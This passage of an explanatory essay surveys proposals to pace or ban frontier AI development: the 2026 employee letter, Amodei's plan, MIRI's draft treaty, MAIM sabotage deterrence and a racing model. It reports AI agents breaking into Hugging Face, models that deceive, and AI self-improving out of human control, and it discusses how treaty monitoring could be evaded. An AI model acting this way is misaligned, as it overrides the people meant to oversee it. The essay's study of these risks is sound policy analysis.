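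Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier AI capability without stopping it. On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the programmer Simon Willison later reported 1,324. Signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

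In an open letter, frontier lab employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, which AI systems increasingly carry out themselves. They wrote that the world lacks such tools (Fortune, 2026) and that society "may need the option to buy time" (Reece, 2026). The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, strongly endorses the request but points out that it is for preparations, not for a slowdown now.

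A company has little reason to slow down alone, because it would lose customers and staff to its competitors and the frontier would advance anyway. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all would do better by cooperating.

In September, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown in frontier development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His first reason was that AI has advanced much faster since the summer because AI systems now help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could hijack computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars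 in damage.

Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of the time. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study how these behaviours arise and how to prevent them. He believes an extra year or two for this work would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

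His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees, so that they can check whether it follows its safety commitments. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, so they would need their governments' help.
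3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and has since begun working with evaluators. This should make promises easier to check, but it doesn't slow development by itself. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would add testing, audits and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

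Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported the September plan. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A common speed limit would tend to help whichever company is ahead keep its lead. Amodei's proposals for legislation and outside evaluators partly answer this objection, provided that someone other than the leading companies sets the limits.

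*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States could not have a moratorium without losing its competitive edge to China. Leavy (2026) makes the same objection in the headline *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

### Would China overtake a slower United States?

Amodei accepts a version of this objection. He writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead. He therefore wants to combine pacing with tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines and better protection against model theft and distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

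The objection assumes that Chinese developers would keep up their present speed when American ones slowed down, and that the slowdown would last long enough to erase the American lead. It also assumes that a Chinese lead would be more dangerous than the risks the slowdown reduces, and that China would be unwilling to slow down too. The two governments only began to explore that last possibility in talks in 2026.

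If American developers slowed down, Chinese progress would probably slow too. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to meet less wind. They copy American models and adopt methods that American developers have already proved, so they would have less to copy if American developers produced less.

A simple illustration shows how much this matters. Let one month of progress be what the leading American developers achieve in a month at normal speed. Suppose the United States leads by L months and slows to a fraction r of normal speed, while China advances at a fraction q of it. The gap shrinks by q − r each month, so the lead ends after:

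L ÷ (q − r) months

The table uses a lead of 6.5 months, in the middle of ChinaTalk's estimate, and assumes that the American developers slow to half speed (r = 0.5). The last column shows how much later they would reach a given level of capability than at full speed.

| China's speed (q) | Months until the lead ends | Months of delay gained by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 8.7 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 13 | 6.5 |
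| 0.75 | 26 | 13 |
| 0.5 | The lead never ends | No limit |

If China's speed does not change (q = 1), the delay equals the lead, however sharply the United States slows down. This is the limit Amodei describes. But if China slows to three-quarters of normal American speed because it has less American progress to follow, the United States can gain 13 months, twice its lead and just enough for the year or two Amodei wants.

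These speeds are assumptions. China's speed would probably fall further as its developers caught up, because they would have almost nothing left to copy. But it could rise above 1 if Chinese developers used AI to automate their research while American law limited how much American developers could do so. The lead would then end in under nine months (see the first row). A speed limit on self-improvement is therefore riskier than the others if only one country adopts it.

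The effect also depends on how the United States slows down. Each further gain in capability requires multiplying computing power, so ChinaTalk argues that American developers could give up a large share of their computing power and lose less ground than one might expect. If each doubling adds about 3.25 months of lead, as the Institute for Progress's figures imply, giving up half of it would shorten their lead by roughly three months.

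ChinaTalk also considers a rule that makes developers hold finished models back for longer safety tests. Developers would keep building better models in private, so this isn't strictly pacing. If following American models saves Chinese developers six months, and American companies hold theirs back for an extra six months, Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from. The real gap might hardly change. But the public would compare the latest Chinese release with an older American model, so the gap would look smaller than it is.

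ChinaTalk concludes that the United States may not need an agreement with China to regulate its own developers. That seems right for a modest slowdown, given China's shortage of chips. It is less convincing for a slowdown of several years, because China's chip industry could improve in that time and the estimate of how much Chinese developers gain by following American ones is uncertain.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questions whether a Chinese lead would be as dangerous as Amodei claims. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in models would lead to military domination when factories, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. Bauschard adds that if AI did become powerful enough to outweigh these factors, the country that built it might not be able to control it.

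The danger of a Chinese lead in AI is easier to show in hacking than in general military power. The browser tests of July 2026 showed how much a few months can matter in hacking, and a Chinese lead of that size could give Chinese hackers a serious advantage for a time. That is a good reason for the United States to stay ahead in hacking, but it doesn't show that a few months' lead in AI as a whole would decide the balance of power.

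### When is a lead large enough?

If the size of the lead limits pacing, policymakers need to know how large a lead they want. Qian put this question to people in Washington who favoured tighter controls on China as a step towards pacing, and none had a clear answer. Amodei writes that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible", but under that aim no lead is ever large enough to start giving some of it up by slowing development.

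Qian argues that fear drives the demand for a larger lead more than measurements do. For a year the usual evaluations had shown Chinese models months behind, yet commentators kept describing China as catching up or about to win. When the benchmarks didn't support this, these commentators pointed to China's engineers, data or electricity, or to how widely people used its models.

Qian's figures suggest that some of these advantages are smaller than they look. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Leading Chinese developers pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do. China's internet doesn't give its developers a great advantage in pretraining either, because only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese and the large Chinese platforms block outside crawlers.

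The United States may not be able to slow down safely, because estimates of its lead over China are uncertain and a government that overestimated the lead might not be able to recover. Some margin is therefore reasonable. But the government could state that margin in advance, for example as nine months on a named index, and begin a slowdown once the lead reached it. Without such a figure, any new Chinese model can become a reason to postpone the slowdown, and Qian warns that "get ahead first" could serve as a permanent argument against regulation.

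In China, the demand for an American lead makes pacing look like another form of containment. *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), a Global Times article reprinted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes several Chinese experts who hold this view. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, says that American companies want everyone else to slow down while they "keep running". Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade says the safety argument is a cover for the companies' own interests. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was less specific, warning against fear-mongering and vicious competition.

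These are opinions in state media, and the experts don't address the incidents that worried Amodei. But his plan gives their opinions some support. He wants to restrict China's chips and its access to American models while seeking its cooperation, so Beijing would have to negotiate while Washington was trying to weaken its position. Amodei could reply that the restrictions give China a reason to negotiate, but they might equally convince Beijing that an agreement would keep it in second place permanently.

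### The Statement on Superintelligence

Other campaigners want to prohibit the most advanced AI instead of slowing its development. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports doing so.

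By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 that the campaign group Ekō had collected. The Future of Life Institute lists eight Nobel laureates and the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed. Support across such political differences is unusual, but the signatures don't measure how many other people would agree.

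The statement is short enough for people with very different plans to support it. It does not specify a capability level that an inspector could measure or who would judge whether scientists agreed. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thezvi interpreted it as forbidding only actions with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence. On that reading, a reasonable version would hardly have affected AI development over the next few years. If Amodei is right about recursive self-improvement, that conclusion is already less certain than in 2025.

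### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has long warned of human extinction from AI, has proposed such a ban in detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty might last for decades, until researchers had several years' record of solving problems in alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

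Scher and colleagues accept the China objection as an argument against the United States stopping alone. They estimate that if it did, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, the next country might catch up within a couple of years. An agreement would therefore have to apply worldwide.

**Compute thresholds.** Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the draft limits the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Developers could train small models freely. Before training a medium-sized model, they would have to submit their code and data, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing at the site. Larger training runs would be illegal, though the treaty's technical body could make exceptions for work such as medical technology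 and self-driving cars.

| Training | Rule in the draft | Time needed on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No report or approval | Up to 7.3 days |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Report, approval and monitoring | 7.3 days to 2 years |
| More than 10^24 operations | Forbidden | More than 2 years |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10^23 operations | Forbidden | More than 73 days |

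The draft's limit is very low by present standards. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the limit. China's draft export rules and the Biden administration's rule on model weights both use a threshold of 10^26, 100 times the limit. The draft limits further training separately because many models above the main limit are already public. People could keep using these models but could not improve them much.

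**Chip registration.** Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to move all clusters of more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, into declared facilities. Each country would give the technical body a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. Companies would still own their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Monitoring would also cover chip factories, so that new chips could not go unregistered.

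**Inspections.** Inspectors would monitor the chips continuously, using cameras, power measurements and rerunning a sample of the declared work. If they could not tell what a facility's chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Member countries could also request a challenge inspection of a suspected secret site, and inspectors would get access within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year.

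**Enforcement.** A government accused of a violation would have five days to explain. If the treaty's Executive Council found against it, the council could demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort it could recommend action to stop the project directly.

The draft also restricts research, including work on more efficient training methods and better AI chips. Governments would track and interview researchers with the relevant skills. Whistleblowers would receive protection and, if necessary, asylum.

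### How long a small cluster would need

Anyone could own 16 H100s without registering them. Scher and colleagues calculate what such a cluster could do under favourable conditions, using a fast 8-bit number format and half the chips' theoretical speed. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second in this format, so the cluster would manage:

16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second

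To reach the prohibited size it would need:

10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about two years

That is long enough to deter most people, and the chips would cost around $500,000. The limit on further training is much weaker. The same cluster could reach 10^23 operations in about ten weeks, so a small group could illegally improve a downloaded model without owning any registered chips. Governments would have to discover this from informants or from the model itself.

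A group could also try to link several small clusters. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they work together over a network, wherever they are. Ten linked sites with 16 H100s each could in theory finish training in ten weeks, though slow connections between them would make it less efficient. Scher and colleagues want to ban research into methods that would make training across separate sites practical.

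### Falling compute needs

The two-year figure assumes that training methods do not improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after two years the small cluster could reach in 81 days the capability that had previously taken it two years. After a little over four years, developers could match a model at the prohibited limit with a training run too small to require reporting.

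Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same line of research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation to about a seventh. Another discovery of that size could undermine the treaty with little warning.

The paper proposes restricting research and letting the technical body lower the thresholds. It acknowledges that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argues that a limit on chips alone would fail because governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers, which it calls wrong and perhaps impossible. According to the paper, the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so governments could watch many of the most important people.

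Proponents of a ban acknowledge that a small team working on a different kind of AI might need few chips and no famous researchers. In the United States, a ban on publishing methods would also face a challenge under the First Amendment. The closest precedent is the law that makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone creates it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that law is constitutional, because the government dropped the best-known case in 1979.

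### Can inspectors tell what a chip is doing?

AI chips are harder to inspect than uranium, which can be measured and sealed, because the same chip can do both permitted and forbidden work. Under the draft, companies could keep running existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish this from training. One method is to connect chips with slow cables. Training a large model normally requires chips to exchange data constantly, while running one requires much less, so companies could still run models over slow cables but not train large ones.

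This distinction is becoming less clear. Much of reinforcement learning consists of the model attempting tasks, which closely resembles ordinary use. Qian cites an estimate that post-training, which includes this work, accounted for about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and would reach 55% by late 2026. Inspectors could check a company's account by repeating a sample of its declared work, but they would need access to valuable code and data.

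Scher and colleagues want chips that can securely report how they are used, and expect these to take two to five more years to develop. Until then, inspectors would need physical access. At sensitive sites, such as military data centres, the draft treaty allows more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. That might make the treaty acceptable to armed forces, but it would weaken checks at some of the places where a government could most easily hide a project.

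The most serious problem is that AI has changed since Scher and colleagues wrote the draft. In August 2025 they judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to help much in creating superintelligence, so leaving people free to run them seemed safe. A year later Amodei was warning that AI systems were helping to build the next ones. If today's models can do that research, companies could use permitted chips for forbidden work. Scher and colleagues foresaw this, warned that governments would then need more invasive controls on how people use models, and presented that prospect as a reason not to wait.

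### Secret projects

Large data centres are hard to hide because of their size and the electricity they use. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

A hidden site with 500 H100s, which would cost about $16 million at 2025 prices, could reach the prohibited 10^24 operations in a little over three weeks, but it would need more than six years to reach 10^26. A site with 10,000 chips could reach 10^26 in about four months, but it would be much more likely to be discovered. The treaty would therefore be better at stopping a secret frontier project than at enforcing its own limit exactly. The proposal sets its limit low partly to leave room for such failures.

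History supports Scher and colleagues' decision to look beyond registered sites. Before 1991, Iraq pursued nuclear weapons in secret while international inspectors visited the facilities it had declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency later adopted a protocol that gave inspectors wider access. Scher and colleagues' proposal would rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and records of chip sales to find what governments don't declare.

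They don't claim this would always work. If a country's leaders suspected another country of secretly building superintelligence, they might have to choose between trusting the treaty and abandoning it. Delay makes this problem worse, because factories keep producing chips and governments may start building secret facilities that don't exist today.

### Who would hold the power

The draft treaty would give governments new authority to track researchers, concentrate computing in supervised facilities and stop training runs. Scher and colleagues concede that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers. They reply that the present course is worse, because a private company could build superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it. They would limit the powers to a narrow purpose and require transparency about their use.

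Their reply is strong if superintelligence is near and its makers could control it. If it is far off, the treaty would concentrate power now to prevent a concentration that is still hypothetical. The United States and China would start as the council's only members, and inspectors from either country could refuse any medium-sized training run in the world. A European company might then need Chinese and American approval for a model that competed with Chinese and American products. The planned exceptions for safe applications would help, but the council's members could veto those too.

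Some critics would prefer a shorter pause, or would let AI systems do much of the alignment research. The paper argues that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, and that early systems are unlikely to be both capable enough to solve the problem and safe enough to trust with it. It proposes a long pause because of how hard it considers alignment to be, a view many AI developers do not share. Amodei, for example, believes companies can build AI safely if they take enough time.

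### Who would enforce the ban

The council could approve a challenge inspection only by consensus, so as long as the United States and China were its only members, either could block an inspection on its own territory. The procedure is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council vote to stop it.

Baruch's 1946 nuclear plan would have denied violators a veto, and the Soviet Union rejected it partly for that reason. The MIRI draft avoids this obstacle by giving the two strongest countries a veto, but this means it cannot force either to comply. Each would have to rely on its own intelligence agencies and on the threat of leaving the treaty. The draft would help by giving both governments all the information the technical body collects.

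Smaller countries would face more pressure. Members would refuse to sell AI chips or the machines that make them to countries outside the treaty, and could add sanctions. Countries that joined could keep using chips under supervision. This might work as long as a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips. Taiwan, which makes most of them, could accept inspections without formally joining, as it does for its nuclear facilities.

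Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for the agreement does not exist. They propose starting with information exchanges and other confidence-building steps, then adding restrictions as concern grows. Malo Bourgon, who heads MIRI, made a more limited proposal in testimony to Canadian members of parliament, available on openparliament.ca. He wants governments to build an "off-switch", meaning the technical, institutional and legal ability to restrict frontier development if they later decide to. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* requested something similar. Both a slowdown and a ban would require ways to count chips and check how people use them.

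Even with those tools, governments would need some response to a country that openly broke the rules and ignored sanctions. The draft would let members take pre-emptive action in self-defence, which could include disabling the country's chips. This might be a credible threat against a small state, but such action against the United States or China could start the kind of conflict the treaty is supposed to prevent.

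## Sabotage as a deterrent, and how a race raises risk

The MIRI treaty would permit an attack on a country's chips only as a last resort. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that powerful countries would attack a rival's most dangerous AI projects even without a treaty, and that fear of such attacks could stop anyone from starting such a project. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), in which neither of two nuclear powers attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

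### Why a bid for dominance would invite sabotage

Suppose China learned that an American company was close to superintelligence. If the company kept control of it, the United States might soon have weapons that China could not resist. If the company lost control, China would be in danger along with everyone else. *Superintelligence Strategy* concludes that China's leaders would not wait to find out which, and that American leaders would reason the same way about a Chinese project. They could disable the project in several ways, from the mildest to the most violent:

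1. Spies read the developers' messages and learn how far the project has got.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly tamper with training data or weights, or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Hackers openly shut down a data centre's cooling or the power plant that supplies it.
4. Armed forces strike the data centre or the power plant.
5. The conflict spreads to many data centres, or to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

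The precedent for secret tampering is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, so a developer might never realise that someone had interfered. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that strikes on data centres are probably unnecessary.

Their theory requires attack to be easier than defence. Nothing currently protects a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. They estimate that an underground one could take three to five times as long to build and that the project could cost several hundred billion dollars. They add that hackers and disloyal employees could still reach it.

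Keeping the standoff stable would take several measures. Each government would have to know how the other was likely to respond at each step, so that it did not mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. The two would agree not to fortify their largest data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their defences against missiles. Companies would build data centres far from cities, and chip controls would keep large numbers of chips away from groups that no threat could deter. Inspections would help governments tell a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary chatbot service. *Superintelligence Strategy* presents these measures as a way to gain time and does not expect the standoff to last for decades.

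### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Satellites can count missile silos and bombers | Satellites can find large data centres but can't see what the chips are computing |
| Speed | Building an arsenal takes years | Estimates of the decisive phase range from days to years |
| Red line | A nuclear attack is unmistakable | AI takes over AI research by degrees |
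| Ability to strike back | Forces that survive an attack, such as submarines, can retaliate | The threat is to act first, before the rival's project succeeds |

Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute that shaped Cold War nuclear strategy, thinks the last difference makes the comparison fail. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he writes that nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, while MAIM depends on a constant readiness to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that MAIM works by pre-emption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They reply that MAIM therefore does not need a guaranteed ability to retaliate, or even for the victim to know who sabotaged its project, because the prospect of losing the project is the deterrent.

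It is also uncertain whether superintelligence would threaten a nuclear power's survival. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not let a country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces or reliably block its missiles. The attacker could not test such an attack realistically, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep critical systems off networks. If Fearon is right, a country that falls behind in AI can still deter an invasion, so it has much less reason to risk a war by sabotaging a rival's data centres. Its nuclear weapons would still offer no protection if a rival lost control of its AI.

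In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* and related criticism, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney raise a different doubt about the premise, asking whether either country could gain a decisive advantage when their models are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a lead of a few months could become enormous if AI systems took over AI research completely. The theory therefore depends heavily on how quickly such a lead would grow, which also determines whether a rival could react in time.

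### Seeing the red line in time

Hendrycks's main example of a red line is a large fleet of AI systems doing AI research without human involvement. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this would be almost the last possible moment to react. If the AI systems needed only days or weeks to reach superintelligence, a foreign government would have to notice, decide and attack within that time.

A developer could also approach the line gradually, giving AI systems a little more of the research each month so that no single month would justify an attack. Drawing the line earlier, at models capable of such research, does not solve this, because a model that is very good at ordinary programming is also likely to be good at AI research. Even the developers can't reliably predict what their next model will do, and a foreign intelligence agency would know less than they do.

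MIRI also finds the case for inspections circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make a rival accept inspectors. But without inspectors, a government may not know when its rival has crossed the line, so its threat is not convincing.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections, months or years pass between fully automated research and superintelligence, and that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no country has tested how destructive it would have to be. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, suggested to Hendrycks that superhuman ability in cyberattacks or biological weapons would be enough to trigger MAIM, and he said only that "it would depend".

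The comparison with cyberattacks is weaker than it seems. Everyone would know if a power grid had gone down, even if nobody had said in advance how large a blackout would be intolerable, but a government might not know whether AI research had been fully automated. Amodei's account of 2026 makes MIRI's worry about gradual progress more pressing, since he says AI systems already help build their successors. An outsider would struggle to tell when that help had become full automation.

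### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which convinces a rival that its project will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens to hurt the rival in some other way. Denial is usually less likely to cause escalation, but it requires sabotage that works.

MIRI doubts that sabotage would work as a deterrent. Developers watch their training runs closely and save copies as they go, so after an attack they could return to an undamaged copy and continue. The Stuxnet cyberattack probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. Computing power for AI can be spread over many sites with different equipment, and operators could switch off the power when an attack began. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, but both kept making progress, though more slowly.

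Critics at RAND reach a similar conclusion about physical attacks. Mazarr writes that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, add that a country loses essentially the same thing whether it gives up its project or has it sabotaged, so it might as well try. That somewhat overstates the case, because a government that stops early saves the money it would have spent on data centres.

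In response, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM can be useful even against a country determined to build superintelligence. The country would have to spend heavily on defences, leaving less for research. If rivals threatened to sabotage only the riskiest methods, it might choose safer ones. And if it fortified its data centres while refusing to talk, its intentions would be clear. *Superintelligence Strategy* made a stronger claim, that countries seeking a monopoly must expect rivals to disable their projects before completion. On the weaker claim, MAIM would slow a race more than prevent one. A slowdown could still be valuable, but developers under constant attack would probably spend much of the extra time on security and repairs.

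Better security would weaken MAIM further. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that under MAIM, AI projects would have to be secure enough to keep out criminals and terrorists, yet open enough for rival governments to spy on and sabotage. It is hard to see how a company could deliberately aim for that level. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other covert methods, only the threat of missile attack would be left, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable. Models such as Anthropic's Mythos could make projects harder to hack sooner by helping defenders, though they could equally help attackers.

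MIRI suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the chip factories and large data centres that its draft treaty would monitor. Attacking these would also set a project back further. However, an earlier line would delay some of AI's benefits.

### Preventive attack and the security dilemma

A preventive attack is one that a country makes because it expects its rival to be stronger later. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites, but held back, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, after which Iraq put far more resources into a secret weapons programme. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons when it was attacked. China and the United States both have them, so the attack on Iran is a poor guide to what would follow an attack on a Chinese or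 American data centre.

MAIM's critics at RAND consider the risk of war its worst fault. Each government would watch the other's AI projects with great suspicion, knowing that a mistake in either direction could be disastrous. Mazarr repeats a warning from his earlier essay with Rehman and Mueller about a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the danger comes from the race itself and would exist even if nobody had thought of MAIM. Russia, for example, has a weak AI industry and might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. They also reject the charge that threats of sabotage are coercive. In their view, the country that seeks total dominance is the aggressor, and a rival that disables that country's project is acting in self-defence.

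Countries may have a motive to attack each other's AI projects with or without a declared doctrine of sabotage, but declaring one could add to the danger because it gives both countries a reason to prepare attacks in advance. In February 2024 American agencies warned that Chinese state hackers had gained lasting access to networks in sectors such as energy and water. A government that found hackers in a power plant could not easily tell whether they meant to stop an AI project or to support an invasion of Taiwan.

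This is what political scientists call a security dilemma. One country takes steps to protect itself, those steps make its rival less secure, and the rival responds in ways that leave both worse off, even if neither wanted a conflict. The dilemma is worst when nobody can distinguish defensive preparations from offensive ones. Better security for an American company's model weights, which Amodei recommends, protects them from thieves, but Beijing may suspect that the company is hiding something. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article for American readers by the inventors of MAIM, describes MAIM as a way to keep a strategic advantage and restrict rivals. Chinese officials could reasonably take that as a plan to hold China back.

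In the same collection as Fearon's chapter, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why AI makes the dilemma hard to solve. Civilian and military AI often do the same things on the same hardware, so telling them apart would require very intrusive inspections. Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading governments and companies form a kind of cartel and agree on markings, separate hardware or safety standards that would make military systems recognisable. Companies would join to keep access to government contracts and large markets.

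Some RAND researchers would rather remove the temptation to attack. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to strike each other's AI projects. The United States would also spread out, conceal and harden its data centres, improve its intelligence on Chinese progress and prepare its infrastructure for AI-assisted attacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also calls for an AI industry that could withstand an attack, and for ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy isn't meant to win the race or slow it down.

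These plans recommend the fortification that *Superintelligence Strategy* advises both countries to avoid. Mazarr can defend this because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment brings total defeat. If he is right, it makes sense to protect data centres and avoid provoking the other side. But if AI systems can suddenly improve themselves out of human control, fortifying a data centre would keep anyone outside from stopping them. The evidence so far does not show which is more likely. Under either view, promising not to attack has little downside until a crisis comes, but neither country could be sure the other would keep the promise.

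### How competition reduces safety

In the RAND and University of Pennsylvania collection, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about the speed of AI development. Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which governments are unsure of each other's capabilities, so faster and more open development might be safer. Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because competitors save time by neglecting safety.

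Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had already built a mathematical model of the process Brundage describes. In its simplest form, two teams race to build the first powerful AI, and one is more capable than the other by D. Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, and each unit of safety reduces its speed by one unit. The team with the higher score, capability minus safety, finishes first. The winner's s is the probability that its AI is safe, and an unsafe AI causes a disaster.

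A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and the other team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for hostility. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers the other team's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that both teams know each other's capability. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by reducing its own safety to just below s − D. It would then expect a payoff of about s − D. If it let the leader win, it would expect (1 − e)s. Overtaking is worthwhile only if:

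s − D > (1 − e)s

Subtracting s from both sides and rearranging gives es > D, or s > D ÷ e. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of:

s = D ÷ e

Safety cannot exceed 1, so a leader with D greater than e takes every precaution. If the leader tried to be safer than D ÷ e, the runner-up would cut its precautions to get ahead, the leader would respond by cutting its own, and both would continue until they reached D ÷ e. The table gives the resulting probability of disaster, 1 − s, for several cases.

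| Lead (D) | Hostility (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 60% |

In the first case, the runner-up would have to cut its safety to 0.2 to win, for an expected payoff of 0.2. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.2 (half of 0.4), so the runner-up gains nothing by overtaking. Halving hostility lets the leader be twice as safe with the same lead.

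At maximum hostility (e = 1), the leader can slow down only by as much as its lead. With less hostility it can slow down more, because the runner-up would rather lose to a safe competitor than win with a dangerous AI. The maximum-hostility case resembles Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over China, but this comparison is an inference, since Amodei does not rely on the model.

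### Information and the number of teams

Armstrong and colleagues also consider races with more teams and teams that know less. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, capability matters more than cutting corners.

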